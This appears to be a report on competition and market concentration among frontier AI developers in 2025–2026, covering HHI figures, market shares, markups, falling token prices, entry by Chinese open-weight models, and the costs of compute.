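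In 2023 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued merger guidelines that use the index. According to *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the agencies presume a merger to be illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. The rise is twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares. In the five-firm market, a merger of the firms with 20 and 10 per cent would add 400 points and trigger the presumption. A merger of the two smallest would not trigger it, because it would add exactly 100. A merger between two of the eight equal firms would add 312.5 points but leave the index at 1,562.5, below the 1,800 threshold.

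The threshold for calling a market "highly concentrated" is partly a policy choice. Paul Hastings' *FTC and DOJ Solidify Expanded Merger Enforcement* notes that the 2023 merger guidelines lowered it from an HHI of 2,500 to 1,800. A market of five equal firms has an HHI of 2,000, so the agencies' label for it changed that year even if the market did not. The Congressional Research Service (2024) adds that the guidelines do not bind courts and that they put more emphasis on market structure and less on market power than earlier versions did. Because the guidelines apply to mergers, a firm that reaches a high share by selling a better product does not violate them, whatever the HHI.

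### Shares in the second half of 2026

The newest figures come from surveys and traffic estimates, and each leaves out a good deal. The main source on business access is *2026* (2026), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures on what companies spend on AI, including application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a company's own software send requests to a model. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports that Menlo's findings rest on a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies. The API shares exclude consumer subscriptions, and Menlo invests in Anthropic, which it ranks first.

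Two other sources measure business use differently. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) covers only AI tools for writing software. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports an August survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for running AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks. The survey counts every company equally, regardless of how much it spends.

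EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers consumer visits to the websites and apps of six assistants. The estimate excludes Meta's assistant and counts sessions, so someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts ten times. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports Synergy Research Group's figures for shares of the cloud infrastructure market. These figures cover all kinds of cloud computing, including much that is unrelated to AI.

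The HHIs below are calculated from these shares. Where a source does not list every firm, the table gives a range or a minimum.

| What the source counts | Largest shares (per cent) | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with six consumer assistants, September | ChatGPT over 81, no rival at 10 | about 6,600 to 6,750 | EconoTimes |
| Business spending on model APIs, September | Anthropic 55, OpenAI 31, Google 9 | 4,067 to 4,092 | Menlo Ventures |
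| Business spending on AI coding tools, 2026 | two companies 70, one of them over half | at least about 2,900 | Rojas |
| Companies' main agent platform, August | OpenAI 33, Google 24, Anthropic 11 | at least 1,770 | Marshall |
| Cloud infrastructure spending, third quarter | Amazon 26, Microsoft 19, Google 16 | about 1,360 | Haranas |

Only cloud infrastructure is clearly below 1,800. Agent platforms almost certainly exceed it once the unlisted platforms, which together have about a third of the companies, are included. The cloud figure offers little reassurance about AI, because AI developers need large clusters of specialised chips, not cloud computing in general. The layers also overlap, since Synergy counts Anthropic and OpenAI as cloud providers, with shares of about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

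Defining the market differently changes the API figure but not the conclusion. Open-weight models account for 4 per cent of business spending on models, and leaving them out would raise the HHI to about 4,400. Counting Google and Anthropic as one firm, because Google's parent company has invested in Anthropic, would add 990 points. That is an upper limit on the correction, because a minority investor does not control its rival's prices.

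### Spending, usage and customers

Anthropic ranks first by API spending but last of these three companies as a main agent platform. Both results can be right because the surveys cover different products, and a bank that runs thousands of agents may spend more than a hundred small firms combined. Spending also depends on price. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that in July Anthropic earned more from tokens than any competitor even though its tokens cost more.

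The gap between spending and usage is largest for open-weight models, which account for 19 per cent of the tokens American companies use but only 4 per cent of their spending. Yue gives average prices per million tokens of $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, which is enough to explain the gap. Spending is the better measure of which developers can pay for the next training run, while usage is more relevant to how many companies a fault in one model would affect.

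Moonshot's Kimi accounts for 61 per cent of spending on open-weight models, and the HHI across developers is about 4,100, as high as for model access in general. But money spent on Kimi need not go to Moonshot, because any company with enough chips can download the model and sell access to it. The HHI would measure market power here only if it used the shares of the companies selling access rather than those of the developers.

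In a fast-growing market, a firm's sales can rise even as its share falls. Google's share of API spending fell from 21 to 9 per cent in a year, while total business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's sales more than doubled. This matters for the threat of entry because a firm with growing revenue can still pay for the research it needs to regain share.

Menlo Ventures writes that the business figures show money following capability, and API shares do follow the same order as Artificial Analysis' index. The consumer figures do not fit that pattern. OpenAI's models ranked second on the index, yet ChatGPT had more than eight times as many sessions as any of the five rivals in the estimate. Habit, brand and a free version probably matter more than small differences in test scores to people who want help with an email.

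ChatGPT has a large share, but several rivals have been growing. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* that ChatGPT's share of web visits fell in the year to May, as Meta AI, Claude, Grok and Perplexity grew quickly. The session estimate is consistent with this. ChatGPT's sessions were largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and began rising again in July, while Claude and Gemini gained sessions over the year to September. The web figures exclude apps and include Meta's assistant, so comparing them with the 81 per cent for September cannot show whether ChatGPT's share has kept falling.

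### High shares with weak pricing power

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card payments by 174 million American consumers. In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of them paid for at least one service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. OpenAI was paid by 2.4 per cent, or more than four in five of these paying customers, and Anthropic by 0.5 per cent. A share as large as OpenAI's would normally suggest that a firm can raise its prices, and the paper uses the payment data to test this.

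These customers are not very loyal. Only 20 to 45 per cent of a provider's subscribers stay for a year, which is less than for many other subscriptions, and more of them switch when a developer releases a major new model. Egan and colleagues estimated consumer demand and found that people differ a lot in how much they value AI but much less in which company they prefer, and that they respond strongly to price. The researchers conclude that providers will have little power over prices unless one builds a model whose quality the others cannot match.

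This is the best evidence so far that a high share and real competitive pressure can coexist in AI, and it supports reading the static figures in Schumpeter's way. But the data leave out free users, who are the great majority, and all business customers. A company that has built its software around one model may find it harder to leave than someone with a $20 subscription. The reservation about quality also applies to the case that worries people most, in which one developer pulls far ahead.

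### Prices, costs and markups

Economists who distrust market shares often look at markups instead, meaning how far a firm's price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. Price equals that cost in a textbook competitive market, so a large markup suggests market power, though much less strongly when most costs are fixed.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion training a model, then sells two billion batches of a million tokens before the model becomes obsolete. Each batch costs $2 to produce. The training cost adds $5 a batch, so the developer has to charge $7 to break even. A price three and a half times the running cost would therefore earn it no profit. If a regulator forced the price down to $2, developers could not recover their training costs and would have no commercial reason to train the next model.

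Fixed costs in AI are large. Menlo estimates that the industry spends $102.5 billion a year developing models, compared with the $176.8 billion a year that businesses spend using AI. Running costs are also significant, because agents can use enormous numbers of tokens. A wide gap between price and running cost would be stronger evidence of market power when running costs make up a larger share of a developer's total costs.

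Low markups are ambiguous too. In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra reported that the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of one more unit. But a firm may also sell at cost for a while to win customers it hopes to charge more later. Korinek and Vipra also warn that below-cost pricing is hard to identify in a new industry with high fixed costs and uncertain demand.

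A more informative test would compare a developer's total revenue from a model with its total costs, including failed training runs and a return for the risk, to see whether any excess lasts. This is close to Bain's definition of a barrier to entry, but it requires accounts for individual models, which developers do not usually publish.

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2026) study markups across the whole American economy in *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*. In their model, markups can change because some firms become more productive, because overhead replaces variable costs, or because fewer firms can compete. They separate these causes by combining data on markups and costs with data on business dynamism, such as how often firms enter and leave. A regulator would likewise need evidence on entry to interpret an AI developer's markup.

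The same caution applies to *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper that finds AI patenting is associated with faster growth in markups, especially in the information and communications sector. Firms that patent more also tend to spend more on research and have to recover that spending through higher prices. The paper also finds that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated. Neither correlation shows which causes the other.

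In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Reiko Aoki (2026) of the Japan Fair Trade Commission proposes using a dashboard of six indices instead of relying on any single number. The indices cover market power, entry and growth, innovation, changes in firms' positions, customer switching, and access to strategic inputs. The weight on each would vary between technologies and over time. Aoki classes market shares, the HHI and markups as traditional measures, and treats measuring market power as a separate task from identifying anticompetitive conduct.

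The dashboard suits an industry where a firm can have a high market share even though its customers switch easily. The dashboard's weakness is that someone must still decide how much weight to give each index. An official who cares most about customer switching could see healthy competition in consumer AI, while one who cares most about access to chips could see a serious problem in the same data. Aoki's approach makes it easier to identify the source of such disagreements.

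The choice of categories can be as misleading as the choice of weights. Whether newcomers are winning, for example, depends largely on whether Anthropic and OpenAI still count as newcomers. *Generative AI* (2026), a report by the consultancy RBB Economics for the technology trade association CCIA, finds the evidence consistent with effective competition, partly because start-ups capture most new revenue from AI applications. Menlo similarly attributes 96 per cent of spending on coding tools to companies founded around AI, but $24 billion of that $34 billion goes to the frontier developers' own products.

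### From natural monopoly to fierce competition

Two versions of the same paper show how quickly a static assessment can go out of date. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, September 2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than two. In the earlier example, one developer could break even at $7 per million tokens, but two that each trained a $10 billion model and split the same sales would each have to charge $12.

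Vipra and Korinek gave other reasons to expect concentration. One developer can adapt a model to many uses more cheaply than several companies can serve those uses separately, the first company to enter the market gains an advantage, and skilled people, data and computing power are scarce. At the time, OpenAI was the clear leader, with GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition only among models behind the frontier. They recommended keeping the market open to challengers and possibly regulating the leading developers like public utilities.

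By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra described a market that they acknowledged was in "stark contrast" to the one in their first draft. They counted 16 developers whose models had passed the original GPT-4, called the competition fierce, and judged the leading models to be close substitutes. One of the top four models came from xAI, a company less than two years old. A regulator who started treating OpenAI as a permanent monopoly in 2023 would have been proved wrong within about a year.

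The 16 companies that had passed the original GPT-4 had reached the old frontier, but were not necessarily competing at the new one. GPT-4 was 20 months old by then and scored 1,186, so OpenAI's newest model would have won about 71 per cent of votes against it.

The revised paper still found large economies of scale and scope that could lead to more concentration later, so it kept its warning about tipping. It also allowed that a breakthrough could put one developer far ahead. But it changed its assessment of how strongly those forces were working at the time, when many investors were willing to pay for another training run.

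Business spending has since become more concentrated. On Menlo's figures, the HHI for model APIs rose from about 2,770–2,910 in 2025 to above 4,000 a year later. The 2023 paper predicted rising concentration, but Anthropic, which ranked fourth on capability in the 2024 paper, gained the most, rather than OpenAI, the leader discussed in the first version.

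## Measuring entry, overtaking and price declines

The HHI shows how concentrated a market is, but not whether the leader has changed. Suppose three developers have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, and a year later the two largest have swapped shares. The HHI is 3,800 on both dates, although a fifth of the market has shifted from one developer to another. A simple measure of turnover is half the sum of the absolute changes in share, which here is (20 + 20 + 0) / 2 = 20 percentage points.

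Turnover of this kind, which Aoki calls market mobility, is one of the six indices on the proposed dashboard. For frontier AI, the indices lead to questions like these:

| Index | Question about frontier AI | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Can a leader keep prices well above its total costs? | Revenue and cost of each model over its life, including training |
| Entry and scaling | Do new developers reach the frontier, and do they then grow? | Time taken to match the best model, and sales a year later |
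| Innovation | How fast do models improve, and who improves them? | Best scores over time, by developer |
| Market mobility | Do leading companies lose their places? | Changes in revenue shares, by company |
| Switching | How many customers move when a better model appears? | Customers' spending before and after a release |
| Access to strategic inputs | Can a challenger get chips, data and staff on reasonable terms? | Supply contracts and prices |

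The same index measures entry and scaling, but a developer can enter without scaling if it releases an excellent model and never wins many customers. Falling prices have no separate index. They can result from innovation, entry or weak market power, so a regulator has to find the cause before treating them as evidence for the dynamic view.

### Counting new developers

The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of models on sale rose from 22 to 453. Most of these models are far too weak to threaten a leader, so the OECD also counted the developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, which rose from 2 to 8 over three years.

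To find this frontier, the OECD combines common benchmarks into one quality score and identifies the model with the lowest price per token at each level of quality each month. Suppose model A scores 60 and costs $10 per million tokens, B scores 55 and costs $4, C scores 20 and costs $0.10, and D scores 50 and costs $5. D is off the frontier because B is better and cheaper. The other three are on it, and C counts for as much as A, even though a customer who needs a score of at least 55 cannot use C.

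The rise from 2 to 8 developers could therefore come partly from new low-priced models. The eight include large technology companies and specialised newcomers from the US and China, and the OECD reports that firms stay on the frontier for only a few months at a time. This is good evidence of competition in AI models generally. But to measure the threat to the leaders, a regulator should count only developers within a stated distance of the best score, and record how long each took to reach that range.

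OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with models on OpenRouter grew from 43 to 85 during 2025. Nearly all the newcomers released open-weight models, and the number of companies with closed models stayed at 10 from April to December. These totals are cumulative, so they don't fall when a company gives up.

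The number of companies that run other developers' models grew even faster, from 27 in November 2024 to 90 a year later. At least ten companies offered each of the 14 most widely available open-weight models, while most closed models had a single seller. This entry lowers the price of running existing models but does not add developers who can train better ones.

Hovenkamp (2026) argues in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* that the entry and growth of Grok and DeepSeek show how vulnerable dominant positions in AI can be. Both cases show that a new company can reach the frontier quickly. They are weaker evidence that it can grow in the business market, where, by Menlo Ventures' figures, all developers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shared about 5 per cent of API spending.

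Some of the most successful entrants also depend on established companies for money. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. If Alphabet owned 10 per cent of a rival, and a customer worth $100 in profit moved from Google to that rival, Alphabet would recover about $10 through its stake. That stake alone would weaken the threat of entry only slightly. An investment matters more if the investor also supplies the entrant's computing power, as Amazon does for Anthropic.

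Chinese developers receive a different kind of help, including state-guided investment funds, public computing facilities and vouchers that reduce companies' computing bills, according to Taboga. He warns against attributing any particular model's low price to subsidies alone, because clever engineering and commercial strategy also lower prices. But entry that relies on public money is weaker evidence that a newcomer could recover its costs without support.

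### Changes of leader

Until early 2024, OpenAI led on capability for long periods. Demirer and colleagues tracked the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held it for roughly a year. From about April 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro briefly took the lead. OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, then raised the top score by a large margin. Since then, the lead has changed more often and by smaller margins.

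Use of the models has been just as unsettled. In 2025, the most popular model on OpenRouter usually kept its position for only a few months. The ten most used models at the end of the year had accounted for 20 per cent of use four months earlier, and none of them existed six months before that.

Turnover among models exaggerates turnover among companies, however. A new model in Anthropic's Sonnet series took most of its use from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other developers. A ranking of models would show a change at the top, even though Anthropic's customers had only upgraded. Competition may have pushed Anthropic to release the upgrade, but the ranking cannot show whether it did.

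The better evidence is that the lead in OpenRouter's traffic changed between companies within a single year, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each having the largest share at some point in 2025. Data on how much revenue moved with the traffic would help, since a model that is cheap or temporarily free can lead in tokens without earning its developer much.

Customers' use of several models is another sign of mobility that can mislead. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of those companies still sent more than 90 per cent of their work to one model. They were probably experimenting, and a leader whose customers are only trying a rival has lost little business so far. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to models and have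 invested in model developers, though anyone can check the OpenRouter figures on public pages.

### How fast prices are falling

Published estimates of the fall in AI prices differ enormously. The table converts them to yearly rates.

| Source | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | Three years to 2026 | About 92 per cent |
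| OECD | Language-model prices, adjusted for quality | January 2024 to April 2026 | About half |
| Zhu | Price per token at a given capability, across models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40 per cent |
| Zhu | Price of the same model from month to month | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 7 per cent |

The fastest rate comes from the research group Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

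The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66 per cent in a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology remove it. If so, the temporary protection Schumpeter described lasts only briefly in AI. At 66 per cent a quarter, an ability that costs $100 at launch costs about $12 six months later. Customers benefit, but an entrant that takes six months to catch up will have to sell at the $12 price.

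The OECD reports that prices fell by nearly 80 per cent in total over 27 months. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to estimate how price varied with capability among the models on sale each month. The estimated fall is about 40 per cent a year, with a wide 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 59 per cent. Posted prices leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate, so the prices those customers pay may have fallen faster or more slowly.

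Zhu's figure and Epoch AI's differ partly because they treat expensive models differently. Suppose ten equally good models each cost $10, and one developer cuts its price to $1. The cheapest way to get that quality is now 90 per cent cheaper, but the average price is only 9 per cent lower. The more customers move to the $1 model, the better the first number describes the market. In practice, many customers have not moved to cheaper models. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence, but open-weight models never reached 30 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025.

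All three estimates depend on benchmark scores, which can overstate progress if the test questions have leaked into a model's training data. When Zhu left out six benchmarks with signs of leakage, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated fall in prices became much smaller under two of the three statistical methods. Benchmarks can therefore rank models reliably without reliably measuring the gaps between them. Estimates also vary between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

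### Falling prices without entry

In the example from Epoch AI, OpenAI undercut its own prices. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) takes the wider trend as a reason to think open-weight models threaten the leaders less than they seem to. A leader's newest models are better than its old ones and cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so when a rival offers last year's quality at a lower price, the leader may already sell that quality for less.

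Prices can fall even if nobody threatens the leader. In the earlier example based on Arrow's work, the monopolist cut its price after its costs fell. Better chips and more efficient models have greatly reduced the cost of running AI. To credit competition with the fall in AI prices, a regulator would need to show that prices fell further than a protected monopolist with the same costs would have cut them.

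The timing of the declines helps a little to explain them. On Zhu's index, half the total fall came in February and September 2025, when new models arrived and the prices of existing models barely changed. The February arrivals included DeepSeek R1, from a little-known Chinese company, and OpenAI's o3-mini. The September arrivals included small versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. New products lowered the price of capability, as Schumpeter would expect, but several came from the leader. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

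Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of cheap models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, while flagship models show almost no downward trend. Models that reason at length cost 31.5 times as much per token, on average, as those that do not. Flagship models have improved a great deal, so a steady price buys more than it used to. Still, we would expect prices to fall unevenly like this if competition mainly restrains the price of abilities that several developers can already offer.

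Even a real fall in the price of a token may not make AI cheaper to use. If the price halves while an agent uses five times as many tokens to finish a job, the job costs two and a half times as much. The OECD warns that agents use far more tokens per task than earlier systems did. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task, adjusted for quality, had fallen, but the token counts came from only one measurement in mid-2026, so this result does not contradict Epoch AI's finding. Epoch AI measures the cost of answering benchmark questions, which already accounts for the number of tokens used, but it does not measure what an office pays to have a report written, checked and corrected.

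### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

Two Chinese releases provide more direct evidence because they show what happened when a challenger arrived. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares them in detail.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Anyone could download R1 and host it, and competition between hosts kept its price close to the cost of renting chips.

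DeepSeek also reported very low training costs. It put the final run for the base model at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A later paper put a further stage of training at about $294,000. Stanford's AI Index estimated that the computing for GPT-4 cost about $79 million. Some analysts doubted DeepSeek's figures, most of which the company reported itself.

Share prices hardly moved for several days, then Nvidia fell by 17.0 per cent between the closes on 24 and 27 January. Investors seem to have reasoned that developers would need fewer chips if a frontier model cost so little to train and run. The largest loss therefore fell on a supplier to the leading developers rather than on the developers, though OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares to fall.

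Investors' fears about chips proved wrong, at least over the next year. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between the quarters ending in April 2025 and April 2026. Cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them, and newer models needed more tokens for each task.

Established developers mostly responded by releasing new products rather than cutting prices. OpenAI released open-weight models that August. Weighted by use, only 0.9 per cent of closed models on OpenRouter changed price in a typical week of 2025, compared with 10.5 per cent of open-weight models. This resembles Schumpeter's account of competition through new products, so a regulator who watched only the prices of existing models would miss most of the response.

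### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot set its price much closer to the leaders' prices than DeepSeek had with R1. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million produced, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

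Although Kimi K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, running all the index's tests cost only 29 per cent less, at $2,437 compared with $3,443. The saving was smaller because Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens in the tests, while the median model produced about 63 million. Kimi K3 was also less than half as fast. Running the tests with xAI's Grok 4.5, a somewhat weaker model, cost $640. Taboga concludes that Kimi K3 was a near-frontier model at a near-frontier price, and that its release showed investors that there was another supplier rather than that the technology had become cheaper.

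The overall stock market fell by about as much as in January 2025, but different companies lost most:

| Change in price (per cent) | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| OpenAI (futures) | not traded | −5.0 |
| Anthropic (futures) | not traded | −1.8 |
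| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1 |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where few people trade, so they are less reliable than share prices. Zhipu made the best open-weight model until Kimi K3 overtook it. Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, depend mainly on selling models close to the frontier. Alibaba also develops such models but has many other businesses. Taboga thinks the new entrant was most dangerous to other challengers, while the American leaders had distribution, customer trust and other advantages that a rival could not get by downloading a model.

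This evidence is suggestive at best. Both periods were in earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were already reassessing semiconductor companies while the US-Iran war was escalating again. Taboga did not try to separate these effects from those of the releases, and warns that the falls may understate or overstate the effect of the models. Investors may also have expected a strong Chinese model for months, in which case the leaders' share prices would already have reflected part of the threat.

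Within days of the release, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. It had entered the market with a capable model and then could not expand when demand was highest. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve those customers, but Moonshot then loses some of the revenue it needs to pay for its next model.

### What the leaders may be holding back

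A few days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the index. Training a frontier model takes much longer than that, so Anthropic must have had it nearly ready and may have planned the release date long before. Some commentators have speculated that American developers keep finished models in reserve and release them when a rival catches up. Taboga found the timing consistent with this but knew of no public evidence confirming it.

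If leaders hold back stronger models, public rankings make challengers look closer than they are. If a developer's best public model scores 60 but it has an unreleased model that would score 70, a rival at 59 is less of a threat than the ranking suggests. The rival is also a less promising investment, because even if it takes the lead, the developer can release the stronger model and pass it before the rival has recovered much of its training cost.

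A better model held in reserve until a rival arrived would be mixed evidence on Schumpeter's claim that competition disciplines a leader before it attacks. The leader may have trained the model because it feared a rival. But customers could not use it until the rival arrived, which suggests that the threat alone was not enough to get it released. If the threat of entry were fully effective, the leader would already be offering its best product at a competitive price, and actual entry would change very little.

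A regulator could investigate this with information that developers already have. For each major model, it could ask when training ended, when safety testing ended and when the model went on sale, then check whether the delays shorten after a rival's release. The dates would help to distinguish delays for safety testing, which is a good reason to wait, from delays for commercial reasons.

### OpenRouter's falling shares

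Taboga also tracked the use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter. Their share of weekly traffic fell from 64 per cent in January 2025 to 23 per cent in July 2026. Their weekly use still grew nearly fortyfold over the same period, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, because total traffic rose from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion. Other models accounted for most of the increase.

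The timing of the four companies' falling share does not fit well with the release of DeepSeek R1. They still had 62 per cent a year after the release, and nearly all the loss came in the following six months. Kimi K3 cannot explain much of the loss either, because it was only a few days old at the end of the period. Taboga reports that cost savings have drawn American companies to Chinese models, including the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

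These shares describe activity on OpenRouter, not the AI market as a whole. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts OpenRouter at just under 1 per cent of the total market for running language models. OpenRouter's users are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, and almost half of their usage is programming. They chose a service designed to make comparing and switching models easy. The figures leave out large companies' direct purchases from Anthropic or OpenAI, and people's use of ChatGPT.

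Open-weight models had 19 per cent of American companies' tokens in Menlo's survey, while models other than the four leaders' closed ones had 77 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter in July. The categories do not match exactly, because the 77 per cent includes some closed models from other developers, but that is unlikely to account for most of the difference.

Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers turnover, token volume, downloads and web traffic as measures of market share. He argues that models reach customers in so many ways that comparable data covering the whole market are hard to find. Regulators therefore have to study the effects of competition directly, and he recommends more use of surveys. OpenRouter is still useful for this if regulators treat its users as a sample of unusually mobile customers. Its data show that a great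 deal of work can move within six months when switching is easy and savings are large. Regulators need to find out how many other customers could move their work as quickly.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

By November 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was more than 14 points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis' index, up from 12 in October. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about five points behind, but that was on an older version of the index, so comparing the June and November figures would exaggerate how much the gap has grown.

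A gap in index points is hard to interpret. Demirer and colleagues caution that an increase from 20 to 21 may not represent the same improvement as an increase from 60 to 61. The time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one is more useful, because we can compare it with how long an entrant needs to recover its costs or how long a regulator is willing to wait.

The available estimates of this delay are older. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics chip a year or less behind the frontier. Larger open-weight models such as Kimi need far more hardware and should be closer to the frontier. Part of their progress may come from distillation, which means training on a leader's outputs. If so, the followers' progress depends on the leader continuing to improve.

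Roodman and Bye's price data suggest that a delay of a few months matters commercially, since the price of a new ability falls fastest during that time. A leader can charge a premium while it is the only developer offering the ability, and then has to offer something better as the price drops. Open-weight models strongly limit what the leaders can charge customers who can wait a year. They give much less protection to a company that needs the best model today, perhaps to find security flaws before an attacker does. That company has to rely on competition among the few leading closed developers.

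## Whether compute, data and self-improvement keep rivals out

To join the few developers at the frontier, a rival must pay for a training run, find enough good data and keep up with leaders whose own models increasingly help with research. These obstacles are serious, but each has weakened in some respects, so a regulator needs to know how large they are and which rivals they keep out.

### The cost of a frontier training run

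Developers seldom publish what they spend on a model, so outsiders estimate it from the amount of computation used. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Taboga reports that Stanford's AI Index put the same model at $192 million and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at $170 million. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs a developer needs to find a design that works.

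Over about 15 years, the computation behind leading models grew 4.1-fold a year. Spending on it grew more slowly, at 3.09-fold a year, because chips became cheaper. If spending kept growing at that rate after 2023, the equivalent of Gemini Ultra would cost between $3.8 billion and $5.7 billion in 2026, depending on the starting estimate. Korinek gave a higher figure in a November 2024 talk. The trend could bring the cost of a model to $10 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion by 2030, according to Markus' Academy's summary of the talk, *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*.

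All of these figures for 2026 are extrapolations, but they can be checked against Menlo Ventures' estimate that the whole industry spends $102.5 billion a year developing models. That would pay for several runs of $4 billion to $10 billion, but not for a single run costing close to $1 trillion. Korinek and Vipra themselves expect the growth to slow eventually, because no industry can outgrow the rest of the economy for ever.

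For a newcomer, how fast the cost grows may matter more than the current cost. If it grows 3.09-fold a year, a company that needs two years to hire researchers and secure chips would face a bill more than nine times as large as when it started planning.

### Who owns the chips and data centres

The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. A newcomer can enter for less, because much of this money pays for running models and serving cloud customers. It can also rent computing power instead of building a data centre. Korinek and Vipra take xAI's quick rise as a sign that the frontier is contestable for anyone willing to spend enough.

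But few companies can spend that much. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), from a Spanish economic research foundation, compares the industry to cloud computing, where several firms may succeed, but only if they can sustain massive investment. The OECD says high energy costs and tighter financing may favour large companies that own their infrastructure over smaller rivals.

Renting also means depending on a small number of suppliers. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, at 90 per cent in 2023. According to Korinek's talk, it was 92 per cent in late 2024, and Nvidia's gross margin was 75 per cent. At that margin, a newcomer that spends $4 billion on Nvidia's chips is buying chips that cost about $1 billion to produce. Google avoids some of this markup by designing its own chips, though it has to pay for the design.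 Nvidia's market share leaves out the chips Google makes for itself, so it overstates how much of the world's AI computation depends on Nvidia.

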